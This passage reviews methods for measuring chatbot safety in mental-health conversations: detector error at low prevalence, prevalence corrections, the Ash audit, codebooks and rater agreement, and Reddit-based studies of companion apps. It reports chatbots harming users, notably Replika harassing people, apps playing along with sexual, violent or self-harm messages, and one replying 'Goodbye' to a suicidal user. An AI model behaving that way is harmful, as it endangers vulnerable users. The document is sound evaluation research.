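Researchers can also flag anything that either of two detectors picks up, which finds more cases but includes the false alarms from both. Using two detectors helps most when they make different mistakes, though both may miss a message written in private code.

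Indirect messages are a good test of these methods. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small classifier that checks chatbot replies, rather than user messages, for encouragement of suicide. It made almost no errors on 1,200 synthetic examples but missed about 11% on a smaller handwritten set of indirect and coded cases.

### False alarms when cases are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces many false alarms when the cases it is meant to detect are rare. In a random sample of 600 conversations, the LLM judge in the Ash study flagged all six true cases and five of the other 594, which gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.2%. At those rates, if 1% of 100,000 conversations involved risk, the judge would flag all 1,000 of them and about 830 others, so its precision would be about 55%. If 0.15% involved risk, it would flag all 150 true cases and about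 840 others, and its precision would drop to about 15%. Precision drops even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases, because there are fewer true cases and nearly the same number of false alarms.

The lower figure is realistic for a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

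The table below applies the same calculation to the error rates in the Ash study and in Nelson and colleagues' tests.

| Detector | Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision if 20% are true cases | If 1% are | If 0.15% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash study's LLM judge | 600 real conversations | 100% | 99.2% | 97% | 55% | 15% |
| Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 97% | 56% | 16% |
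| Verily filter | 794 NVIDIA messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 64% | 7% | 1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 1,800 simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 81% | 39% |
| OpenAI moderation | 794 NVIDIA messages | 88.2% | 89.9% | 69% | 8% | 1% |

Researchers often test detectors on data in which a fifth or even half of the examples are true cases. *From Reliance to Overreliance* uses one positive example for every four negative ones, so that rare and common behaviours can be compared fairly, and warns that the resulting precision does not apply to the full set of conversations. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tests LLM judges on hidden manipulation in chatbot replies, the judges' precision was high when manipulation was common but fell sharply when 5% of the replies were manipulative.

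The measured rate of sensitive content also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. Farinhas and colleagues had psychologists play patients in conversations with a chatbot, and other psychologists labelled 67 of the conversations. Only 3.7% of user messages signalled a risk, but 25.4% of conversations contained at least one such message. Similarly, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 16% of harmless conversations with 17 user messages.

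### Correcting a count for the detector's errors

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can estimate the true prevalence from the share of conversations it flags. The flagged share is made up of true cases that the detector caught and harmless conversations that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

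prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, measures how common rule-breaking posts are. When violations are rare, false positives distort the count more than missed cases do. If 0.1% of posts break the rules, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the flagged posts are false alarms. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends correcting the count once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

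But researchers also have to estimate the error rates, usually from a small sample. Suppose the Ash study's judge flags 1.0% of a new batch of conversations. With its measured false positive rate of 0.84%, the corrected prevalence is about 0.16%. The 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.3% to 1.9%. At 0.3%, the corrected prevalence is about 0.7%, and at 1.9%, it falls below zero. So the batch could contain no true cases or several times as many as the best estimate.

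The correction is also unreliable when the detector is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that if sensitivity is not much higher than the false positive rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an LLM judge found only about 20% of the defects in chatbots that handle customers' transactions. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations, the true share with defects could be from 29% to 56%, and if it flags none, the true share is still unknown.

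### Slingshot AI's audit of Ash

Stamatis and colleagues' study of the Ash app shows how these methods work together on real conversations. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, was auditing its own product, and it also helped fund one of the two researchers who don't work there.

The team drew the 20,000 conversations at random, half from each month, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash's safety classifier checks messages as users write them and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk. For the audit, an LLM judge also labelled each conversation four times, since a model can give different answers about the same text. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled their disagreements.

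In September, the judge ran four times on each conversation, and one flag was enough to send the conversation to the psychologists. The judge flagged 576 conversations, of which the classifier had already caught 300. The psychologists read the other 276 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45 of them (16%). They couldn't keep up with that much reading, so in December the team required three flags. The judge then flagged 224 conversations, of which the classifier had caught 156, and the psychologists confirmed 35 of the remaining 68 (51%).

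Over the two months, that makes 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. In 77 of them the chatbot had nevertheless given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent:

- One user mentioned self-harm only through an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation.
- In another conversation, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. It recommended one two conversations later.
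- In the third, the chatbot talked the user through an urge to self-harm, and the user later wrote that it had passed. This user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days afterwards.

The team counted all three as failures. This standard is strict, but it tests only whether resources appeared, and a reply can include a hotline number and still be bad.

The three failures amount to 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged, or 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases. Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38%. But 456 of those 800 conversations count as successes because the classifier caught them, and the psychologists did not check whether these users were really at risk. The 3.75% is how often the chatbot failed to give resources in confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. It is probably too high as a failure rate for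 everyone at risk, because it leaves out the users whom the classifier caught.

The 80 missed cases also suggest that the classifier would be a poor way to count users at risk. Six conversations in the random sample of 600, or 1%, involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations would involve them, and the classifier would have missed about 40% of those. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only six cases. The true share missed could be anywhere from under a fifth to nearly all.

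In the main audit, psychologists saw only conversations that the judge or the classifier had flagged. Clinicians therefore also read the random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what either detector had found. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each.

Six cases are too few to show that the judge misses nothing. The 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. Using the lower figure, Stamatis and colleagues estimate that there could have been about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations instead of three. This assumes that the judge notices cases the chatbot mishandles as reliably as cases the chatbot handles well, but a message obscure enough to confuse the chatbot may well confuse the judge too. The sample can't test this assumption because the chatbot handled all six cases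 well.

### What zero failures can prove

Failures can occur in the wider population even if a sample contains none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When n is large, this limit is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For Ash, the limit is about 3/600, or 0.5%.

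The rule is valid only if the sample is random and the reviewers recognise failures. Stamatis and colleagues also apply it to 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two runs, and get a limit of 0.94%. But the psychologists read only 276 September conversations in total, so they cannot have checked all 318.

The 0.5% limit also applies to the failure rate across all conversations, but only 6 of the 600 involved risk. The chatbot could fail to give needed crisis resources only in those 6. If 1% of conversations involve risk, an overall failure rate of 0.5% means that the chatbot fails to give crisis resources in half of the conversations that call for them.

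For those people, the relevant result is zero failures in six. The rule of three is inaccurate for such a small number, so we find the limit by solving the full formula, (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.39. The audit is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39% in conversations that involve risk, although it gives no evidence that the rate is that high.

To bring that limit down to 5%, clinicians would need about 60 conversations that involve risk, with no failures. To find 60, they would have to read about 6,000 random conversations at a prevalence of 1%, or about 40,000 at 0.15%.

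### Counting harmful conversations in a small study

A small team can't read 40,000 conversations, but if it reads only the flagged ones, it will miss cases. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 user turns that neither of their two detectors had flagged and found that four should have been (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%). The detectors had flagged 4.96% of all turns. If those 29 turns are typical of the unflagged ones, the detectors missed more cases than they flagged, even at the low end of the interval.

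A two-part sample deals with this by drawing conversations at random from both the flagged and unflagged groups. Suppose a team has 100,000 conversations, a detector flags 2,000 of them, and the team has time to read 1,000.

| | Conversations | Read | Harmful | Rate | Estimated harmful in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 400 |
| Unflagged | 98,000 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 490 |
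| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 83 | | 890 |

The estimate is 890 harmful conversations, or 0.89%. A team that read only flagged conversations would have reported just the 400 that were flagged, and could not have learned that the detector's sensitivity in this example is about 45% (400/890).

The 400 is more reliable than the 490 because it is based on 80 harmful conversations rather than three. Its 95% interval is roughly 320 to 480. The rate behind the 490 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%, which is about 100 to more than 1,400 conversations. Each unflagged conversation that the team reads counts as 163 in the total, so changing one disputed label would change the total by 163.

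Combining the two groups without weights would greatly overstate how common harmful conversations are. The team found 83 harmful conversations among the 1,000 it read, but that 8.3% is more than nine times the estimated prevalence because the team deliberately read so many flagged conversations.

This design gives only a slightly more precise estimate of the total than reading 1,000 conversations chosen at random. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is about 285 conversations for the two-part sample and 297 for the random one. Reading 100 flagged and 900 unflagged conversations would reduce it to about 245. But reading 400 flagged conversations gives the team 83 harmful ones to study, compared with about nine from the random sample.

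Dobi and colleagues use a finer version of this method at Pinterest. They give each post its own chance of selection, which rises with its number of views and with a risk score from an existing safety model, rather than splitting posts into two groups. They then weight each selected post by the inverse of that chance, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. Because every post has some chance of selection, inaccurate risk scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

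## How is a reply judged harmful, and do the judges agree?

Every estimate of how often chatbots give harmful replies depends on what researchers decided to count as harmful. They write these decisions down in a codebook, a set of definitions and examples that raters use to label each reply. The raters may be clinicians, research assistants, paid online workers or an LLM judge.

### Four standards of harm

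Some teams base their criteria on clinical guidelines. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used guidance on crisis intervention to write five yes/no questions about replies to people who are suicidal, harming themselves or in despair. A reply earns one point each for showing understanding, offering a coping strategy supported by psychology, asking open questions, checking explicitly for danger, and referring the person to further help. None of the questions covers dangerous content, so a reply could in principle earn all five points and still contain a dangerous suggestion.

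Benson and colleagues argue that standards for therapists fit general-purpose chatbots poorly, since their developers don't intend them as therapists. They turn instead to mental health first aid, which teaches people without clinical training to help a friend in distress. Practitioners and people who have had the relevant disorder voted on each guideline over several rounds, and a guideline was kept only if 80% of each group supported it. Under the guidelines, first aiders should encourage the person and urge them to get professional help if symptoms last or disrupt daily life. They should not attempt a diagnosis or overwhelm the person with information.

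A company can also write its own standard. OpenAI's guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe desired and undesired replies, and the company reports how often its models comply with them. Outside experts review the definitions, but OpenAI makes the final decision on them. It also warns that figures from different periods may not be comparable, because the definitions change.

A fourth option is to judge replies against ordinary good support. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) had raters mark replies to unhappy Reddit users as dismissive, minimising or unrealistic. A minimising reply might tell a burned-out student that everybody goes through this and that they should drink more water. Raters using this standard flag false cheer, which is unpleasant but often not dangerous.

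Standards can contradict each other. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote seven criteria for replies to people with delusions or hallucinations. Under these criteria, a reply is unsafe if it endorses or embellishes the belief, but also if it challenges it, gives any advice beyond seeking professional help, or encourages the user to keep talking.

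OpenAI published a sample reply to show how its improved model should respond to a user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot states that no aircraft can do this, lists calming exercises, asks which part is the most frightening, and recommends professional help and a crisis line. The reply therefore passes Reese and colleagues' test on referral but fails at least three of their six other tests.

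It isn't obvious who is right. Reese and colleagues worry that a user whose belief is challenged will look for more reasons to hold it. But they also cite guidance for clinicians that recommends encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and offering other explanations, which a rater may struggle to distinguish from a challenge. Their rule on advice also conflicts with Cai and colleagues' scoring, which deducts a point if a reply offers no coping strategy, and both codebooks apply to a suicidal person who hears voices.

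### One reply under two standards

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his antidepressants make him feel numb. The chatbot says that this sounds miserable, suggests that he stop the tablets for two weeks to see whether his feelings come back, and recommends that he see his doctor about his mood.

| Part of the reply | Checklist based on mental health first aid | Clinical standard for medicines |
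|---|---|---|
| Says that it sounds miserable | Good, because it takes him seriously | Good |
| Suggests two weeks without the tablets | Not on the checklist | Harmful, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and bring the depression back |
| Recommends seeing a doctor | Good, because it refers him to a professional | Too late, because he should see the doctor before he stops |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Harmful |

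A sensible first aider would probably object to the second sentence. But a rater who labels only what is on the checklist would pass the reply, and an LLM judge with the same checklist might too. The researchers could fix this by adding a rule about medicines. Adding a rule wouldn't resolve the disagreement over delusions, because both standards already cover that behaviour and they contradict each other.

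### What the rater labels and sees

Suppose the man replies that he'll stop tonight, and the chatbot tells him to ring his doctor first. Raters who label each message would record one bad reply and one good one. If they label the whole conversation instead, they need a rule for combining the two. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested one such rule, the VERA-MH codebook, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. The codebook has five dimensions of safety, such as recognising risk and guiding the user to human care, and a single serious failure on a dimension sets its rating for the whole conversation. This makes sense if one bad reply can lead to a death, but it also gives the chatbot more chances to fail in longer conversations. The problem is greater in a study that labels users, since somebody who has chatted every day for a year has received thousands of replies.

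The verdict also depends on what the rater knows about the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), an LLM judge used a seven-point scale to rate the safety of answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. When given only the question and the answer, the judge scored the answers at about 5 ("safe"). When also given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it scored the same answers at about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the score stayed the same or rose slightly, so adding a profile did not in itself lower the score.

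Nobody checked these scores against human ratings. Kempermann and colleagues see the similar pattern across all three chatbots as some evidence that the judge is reliable, but a judge that scores too harshly when it detects signs of vulnerability would produce the same pattern. The chatbots weren't shown the profiles, so a low score means that the advice would be risky for that person, not that the chatbot failed to use information it had. In a second experiment, adding up to five facts about the user to the questions didn't fully close the gap between the two kinds of score.

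Researchers also have to decide whether a reply can be harmful because of what it leaves out, as it can under the VERA-MH codebook. Bentley and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The judge rated 45 of them as having a high potential for harm because the chatbot never established whether the user was suicidal or in danger. Only two got that rating for sharing information about suicide methods, and one for diagnosing the user. If the codebook had not counted omissions, the same chatbots would have looked far safer.

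Studies also differ in whether they use a yes/no label or a scale. Cai and colleagues chose yes/no questions because raters agree on them more often and readers can trace each point to something in the reply. Reese and colleagues chose them partly because an earlier study with a ten-point scale had found very little agreement between LLM judges and people. But a yes/no label puts a clumsily worded hotline referral in the same group as encouragement to die, so other teams, including Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, grade severity.

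Bentley and colleagues' raters could label each dimension "best practice", "high potential for harm" or, in between, less than ideal but unlikely to cause harm. They could also mark a dimension as irrelevant to the conversation. The middle category was the most common, with 33.6% of the clinicians' ratings, and 23.9% were "high potential for harm". If the scale is reduced to a yes/no rate, the share of bad ratings is 24% or 57%, depending on whether the middle category counts as bad.

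### How researchers build a codebook

Researchers usually begin by reading existing guidance or by reading transcripts to see what goes wrong in them, as *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) did to arrive at its 28 codes. They then draft definitions, have at least two people label the same examples separately, and revise the definitions based on where the labels differ.

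A first draft of the rule for the antidepressant example might be "tells the user to stop a medicine". One rater applies this to the reply above, but another doesn't because the chatbot only suggested stopping. A third also applies it to a reply that explains how doctors reduce a dose. The revised rule could read: "Encourages the user to stop, skip or change a prescribed medicine before speaking to whoever prescribed it. Include suggestions. Exclude general information about how people come off medicines." The team would add an example of each and test the rule on new replies.

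If researchers revise a definition until they agree about ten difficult cases, their agreement doesn't show that the definition will work on the next hundred. Reese and colleagues therefore set aside three of their 19 test messages for training the raters and revising the criteria, in consultation with three psychologists and two psychiatrists. Two raters then separately labelled 64 replies to the other 16 messages, and discussed their differences only afterwards to agree on final labels. Neither rater had clinical training, so a psychiatrist might apply the same criteria differently.

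VERA-MH has a more detailed form, with 30 items that each describe a particular behaviour. Its developers published a draft and collected comments from clinicians, AI developers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. While clinicians rated the conversations, Bentley and colleagues recalculated their agreement after every 30, in case their standards were diverging, and gave the clinicians general feedback.

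### Measuring agreement

The share of replies on which two raters agree can be misleading. If both of them call nearly everything harmless, they will agree most of the time even if they choose the exceptions at random. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each labeled replies "harmful" at random, at the same overall rate as in their actual ratings.

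OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged whether its models' replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, also depends on how many replies they marked as undesirable, and OpenAI did not include that number in its announcement.

| Share each clinician marks as undesirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
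|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

At the 20% share, if one clinician marks 20 of 100 replies as undesirable, the other will have marked only about six to nine of those 20, compared with four expected by chance. OpenAI deliberately picked difficult conversations, so the share of undesirable replies may have been high and the kappa closer to the top row, but even there the clinicians' agreement is only moderate.

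Kappa falls when harmful replies are rare, even if the raters are just as accurate. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 3% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.76 if half of the replies are harmful, but 0.53 if only 5% are. A low kappa from ordinary traffic is not directly comparable with a high one from a test set full of bad replies, so a study should also report the raw agreement and the share of replies labeled harmful.

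A single kappa for a whole codebook can also hide low agreement on individual labels. Reese and colleagues' two raters had a kappa of 0.80 over all seven criteria. Three LLM judges scored between 0.56 and 0.75 against the final human labels, and a majority vote of the three scored 0.74. The best judge matched the human labels perfectly on whether the reply failed to recommend professional help, but the majority vote scored only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the delusion. A study that used these judges could count missing referrals with some confidence, but not embellished delusions, the chatbot harm many people fear most.

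Some researchers who use severity scales report how often two ratings are within one level of each other. On a four-level scale this is a lenient test, since two people who choose levels at random will pass it 62.5% of the time. It is even more lenient when most replies are harmless. Suppose that of 1,000 replies, 900 have no problem, 60 have a mild one, 30 a moderate one and 10 a severe one. A judge that rates every reply "mild" is within one level 99% of the time, but exactly right only 6% of the time. A one-level difference can also be the one that matters most, if a company investigates severe cases but not moderate ones.

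### Correcting a harm rate for the judge's errors

Even a judge that agrees well with clinicians overall may miss many of the worst replies. In Bentley and colleagues' study, four LLM judges agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But the judges gave the worst rating in only 77% to 85% of the cases where the clinicians did.

Researchers can adjust for such errors with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which they also use when counting sensitive conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to LLM judges.

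If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 (a false positive rate of 0.05), and it calls 9% of replies harmful, the true rate is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. Of 1,000 replies, 50 are harmful, and the judge catches about 42 of them. It also flags about 48 of the 950 harmless replies, so more than half of the replies it calls harmful are harmless.

The raw figure can also be too low. Lee and colleagues show that for each judge there is a rate of harmful replies at which its two kinds of error cancel out. For this judge the rate is 25%. The judge overstates the problem when fewer than 25% of replies are harmful and understates it when more are. In ordinary traffic, where harmful replies are rare, chatbots therefore tend to look worse than they are. On a test set of hard cases, they may look better than they are.

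With harm this rare, the corrected rate again depends most on specificity. The rate is 5% at a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.85. It would rise to 7.3% if the specificity were 0.97 and fall to 2.6% if it were 0.93. Lowering the sensitivity to 0.77 would raise the rate only to 5.6%.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 replies, and researchers estimated its error rates from 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies that people had also labelled. The 95% interval for the share of harmful replies runs from 0% to about 9%. If people label another 800 harmless replies, it narrows to between about 3% and 7%. If they label another 800 harmful ones instead, it hardly changes. In this example, clinicians would therefore improve the estimate more by labelling harmless replies, even though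 the harmful ones are more interesting.

A judge's error rates on one chatbot may not apply to another. Suppose chatbots A and B both give harmful replies 5% of the time, but B writes longer answers, which lead the judge to flag more harmless replies by mistake. Its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.92 for B, and it flags 9% of A's replies and 11.9% of B's. A researcher who corrects both figures with the error rates for A will report 5% for A and 8.6% for B, and wrongly conclude that B is considerably more dangerous.

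*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a real case in which this practice reversed a comparison. Two models answered biology exam questions, and the shared correction confidently favoured the less accurate one. Judges of sensitive conversations may be just as uneven. In Bentley and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 for conversations with Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale that works much like kappa. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations. Researchers who compare chatbots should have people label a sample of replies from each one.

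All of these corrections treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have already settled their disagreements, which is a lot to assume when the replies are to people in distress.

### Is disagreement error or principle?

One view is that disagreement is mostly noise. Raters get tired, misread messages and interpret vague definitions differently. On this view, researchers should write clearer definitions, train the raters and take a majority vote. Bentley and colleagues' results support this. Six clinicians used the detailed form, with three rating each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two raters. Six professionals who checked Cai and colleagues' yes/no questions reached a kappa of 0.70.

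Other researchers think disagreement is often evidence that no single standard exists. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. After 90 minutes of training, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. Their agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

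The psychiatrists agreed least about "boundaries", meaning whether the chatbot was clear enough about its own limits. One of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another used only 3, 4 and 5. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. If a score below 3 counts as a failure, the first psychiatrist failed at least 92% of the replies and the second failed none.

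Random error wouldn't produce such a regular pattern, and the raters explained it in interviews. The strict psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. The raters also had different priorities. One first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, another whether a cold but safe reply would make the person close the chat and never ask for help again, and the third whether a reply would suit people from different cultures. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds, and that longer training might only pressure them to conform.

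The evidence that the psychiatrists agree is strong for boundaries but weaker for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so it is unknown how often they would have scored a reply differently a month later. The intraclass correlation is also low when the replies are similar in quality, because there is little real variation to detect. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high scores on the two harm factors as a sign of more harm, which makes the psychiatrists' overall averages hard to interpret.

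Jafari and colleagues also emphasise that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics. The average deviation was about 0.60 points for replies about suicide and hallucinations, against 0.46 for replies about attention deficit disorder. This difference of about 0.14 points on a five-point scale is too small to show that experts agree about mild problems but disagree about serious ones.

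Low agreement is common when people rate conversations by overall impression. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) lists five datasets of ratings for qualities such as safety, politeness and how well doctors communicate with patients. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.24 to 0.44. It was lowest for safety, where 123 people rated each example, because adding raters makes the average rating more precise but doesn't make the raters more likely to agree.

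Bentley and colleagues probably found high agreement, and Jafari and colleagues low agreement, largely because they asked raters different questions. Anyone can answer "Did the chatbot give a specific crisis resource?" by checking the transcript, but to answer "How severe is the potential harm?" a rater has to imagine who the user is and what they will do next. All six of Bentley and colleagues' clinicians also worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, and may have shared habits that outside clinicians lack. Even so, when two of them disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

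A detailed form shifts the disagreement about standards from the raters to the people who write the form. Reese and colleagues' raters could all agree that a reply challenges a delusion, and OpenAI's clinicians could still think the reply is good. High agreement shows that raters can apply a rule consistently, which a study needs, but it isn't evidence that the rule protects users. To test that, researchers would have to compare what happens to people who receive different replies.

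Researchers can at least show where judges disagree. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start, that studies report agreement separately for each factor, and that the replies on which experts disagree most get extra review. Researchers can also report more than one rate of harm. Suppose three clinicians label 1,000 replies. All three call 20 of them harmful, exactly two call another 30 harmful, and only one calls a further 60 harmful. The rate is 2% if the clinicians must be unanimous, 5% by majority vote and 11% if one clinician is enough. A company that is choosing which replies to investigate should probably use the 11%, because a false alarm leads to little more than an extra review. A newspaper that wants to call a chatbot's replies harmful can defend the 2% more easily, because all three clinicians agreed on those replies.

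## What have analyses of public conversations found?

Researchers have found many bad replies in conversations that users posted online or agreed to publish. They have learned much less about how often chatbots give such replies, partly because people chose to share many of these conversations.

### Companion apps

The earliest evidence from real users concerns companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or lover. In *Chatbots and mental health* (2023), De Freitas and colleagues examined consumers' messages to two such apps, tested how several apps performed, and ran an experiment on people's reactions to risky replies. Mental health crises came up in a "nonnegligible minority" of the real conversations. The apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly, and people reacted badly to unhelpful and risky replies.

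The apps of 2023 are long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest. They also can't be combined into a rate of mishandled crises, because the crises occurred in real conversations but the mishandling was found in a performance test that used messages from researchers. Real users may express distress quite differently, as the Ash user with the private code did.

Later researchers turned to Reddit, where users of companion apps post screenshots of their chats. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on six years of posts, up to March 2023, from a forum about the app Replika. Software extracted the text from the screenshots and identified the speaker by each message's position on the screen. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. Using manual and AI-assisted analysis, the team found harmful behaviour by Replika in 10,371 of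 the excerpts (29.3%).

Zhang and colleagues sorted this behaviour into six categories: harassment, verbal abuse, self-harm, misinformation, privacy violations and "relational transgression", which covers harms like those in human relationships. They also classified the chatbot's role by whether it started the harmful exchange and how directly it took part. This helps developers because a chatbot that harasses people unprompted needs a different fix from one that goes along with a user's harmful plan. The 29.3% is a share of the excerpts users chose to post, not of all conversations with Replika.

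In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with several companion apps, including Character.AI and Chai, using screenshots from Reddit posts made in 2022 and 2023. An AI model transcribed the screenshots, with about 90% accuracy in a check of 200. The resulting dataset had more than 30,000 dialogues, half of them with five messages or fewer.

Chu and colleagues ran the dialogues through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores each message from 0 to 1 for each type of harmful content. They counted content as extreme if it scored above 0.5 for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm, and found it in 26.78% of dialogues. Zhang and colleagues' figure is close, at 29.3%, but it covers only what the chatbot did, including spreading misinformation, while Chu and colleagues' figure includes users who swear at the chatbot.

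### Who introduces the harmful content?

Chu and colleagues write that users "overwhelmingly initiate" harmful dialogue and do so more often than chatbots in every category. They base this on who sent the first message to cross the 0.5 threshold. Their counts, grouped here by the message's position in the dialogue, don't support such a strong claim.

| Type of content | Users, position 1 | Chatbots, position 1 | Users, positions 2–4 | Chatbots, positions 2–4 |
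|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |

Users have more messages than chatbots in every category at position 1, but after that they have more only on self-harm. Over all four positions, the two sides are almost level on sexual content (1,268 to 1,262), and chatbots have more messages on violence (1,909 to 1,476) and harassment (2,339 to 1,947). This is partly because chatbots write more messages overall, about 100 for every 83 from users. Adjusting for this makes the two sides level on harassment and leaves chatbots slightly ahead on violence.

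Even a corrected count couldn't show whether the user or the chatbot was offensive first, because a screenshot begins wherever the user cropped it. A user who insults the chatbot in the first visible message may be responding to an offensive reply that was cropped out.

### Do chatbots play along?

Chu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort chatbots' replies to extreme user messages into five types, including refusing, retaliating and playing along. Chatbots played along with roughly 60% to 70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassment. They refused less than 10% of the time. When users wrote about self-harm, polite refusals rose to about 12%, and about 27% of replies were incoherent or didn't answer.

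These percentages are rough because GPT-4.1's labels were only 61.3% accurate when checked against two people's labels for 100 of the replies. Nearly four in ten labels may therefore be wrong. If GPT-4.1 tends to mislabel retaliation as playing along, for example, the true rate of playing along could be much lower.

Whether playing along is harmful also depends on the conversation. A user who is writing a horror story with the chatbot wants it to respond in character to a murder, but the moderation tool will still flag the scene as violent. Playing along with a suicidal user could be fatal. In one published example, a user tells a chatbot that they will try to end their life that night, and it answers only "Goodbye". Researchers studying crises would need to read the dialogues to tell these cases apart.

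Chu and colleagues also conclude that chatbots mirror and amplify users' emotions. The evidence for mirroring is good, though the effect is modest. When a user's joy score rose by 0.1, the chatbot's rose by about 0.033. For the same rise in anger, the chatbot's score rose by about 0.011. The evidence for amplification is weaker. Chatbots' replies to very angry messages were angrier than their usual replies, but amplification would mean that the replies were angrier than the user.

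The forums may also encourage people to post extreme material. Chu and colleagues found that humour and entertainment was the most common theme in Reddit users' responses to posts of harmful chatbot messages. A user who expects laughs has a reason to provoke the chatbot and post the worst thing it wrote. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample over-represents extreme exchanges.

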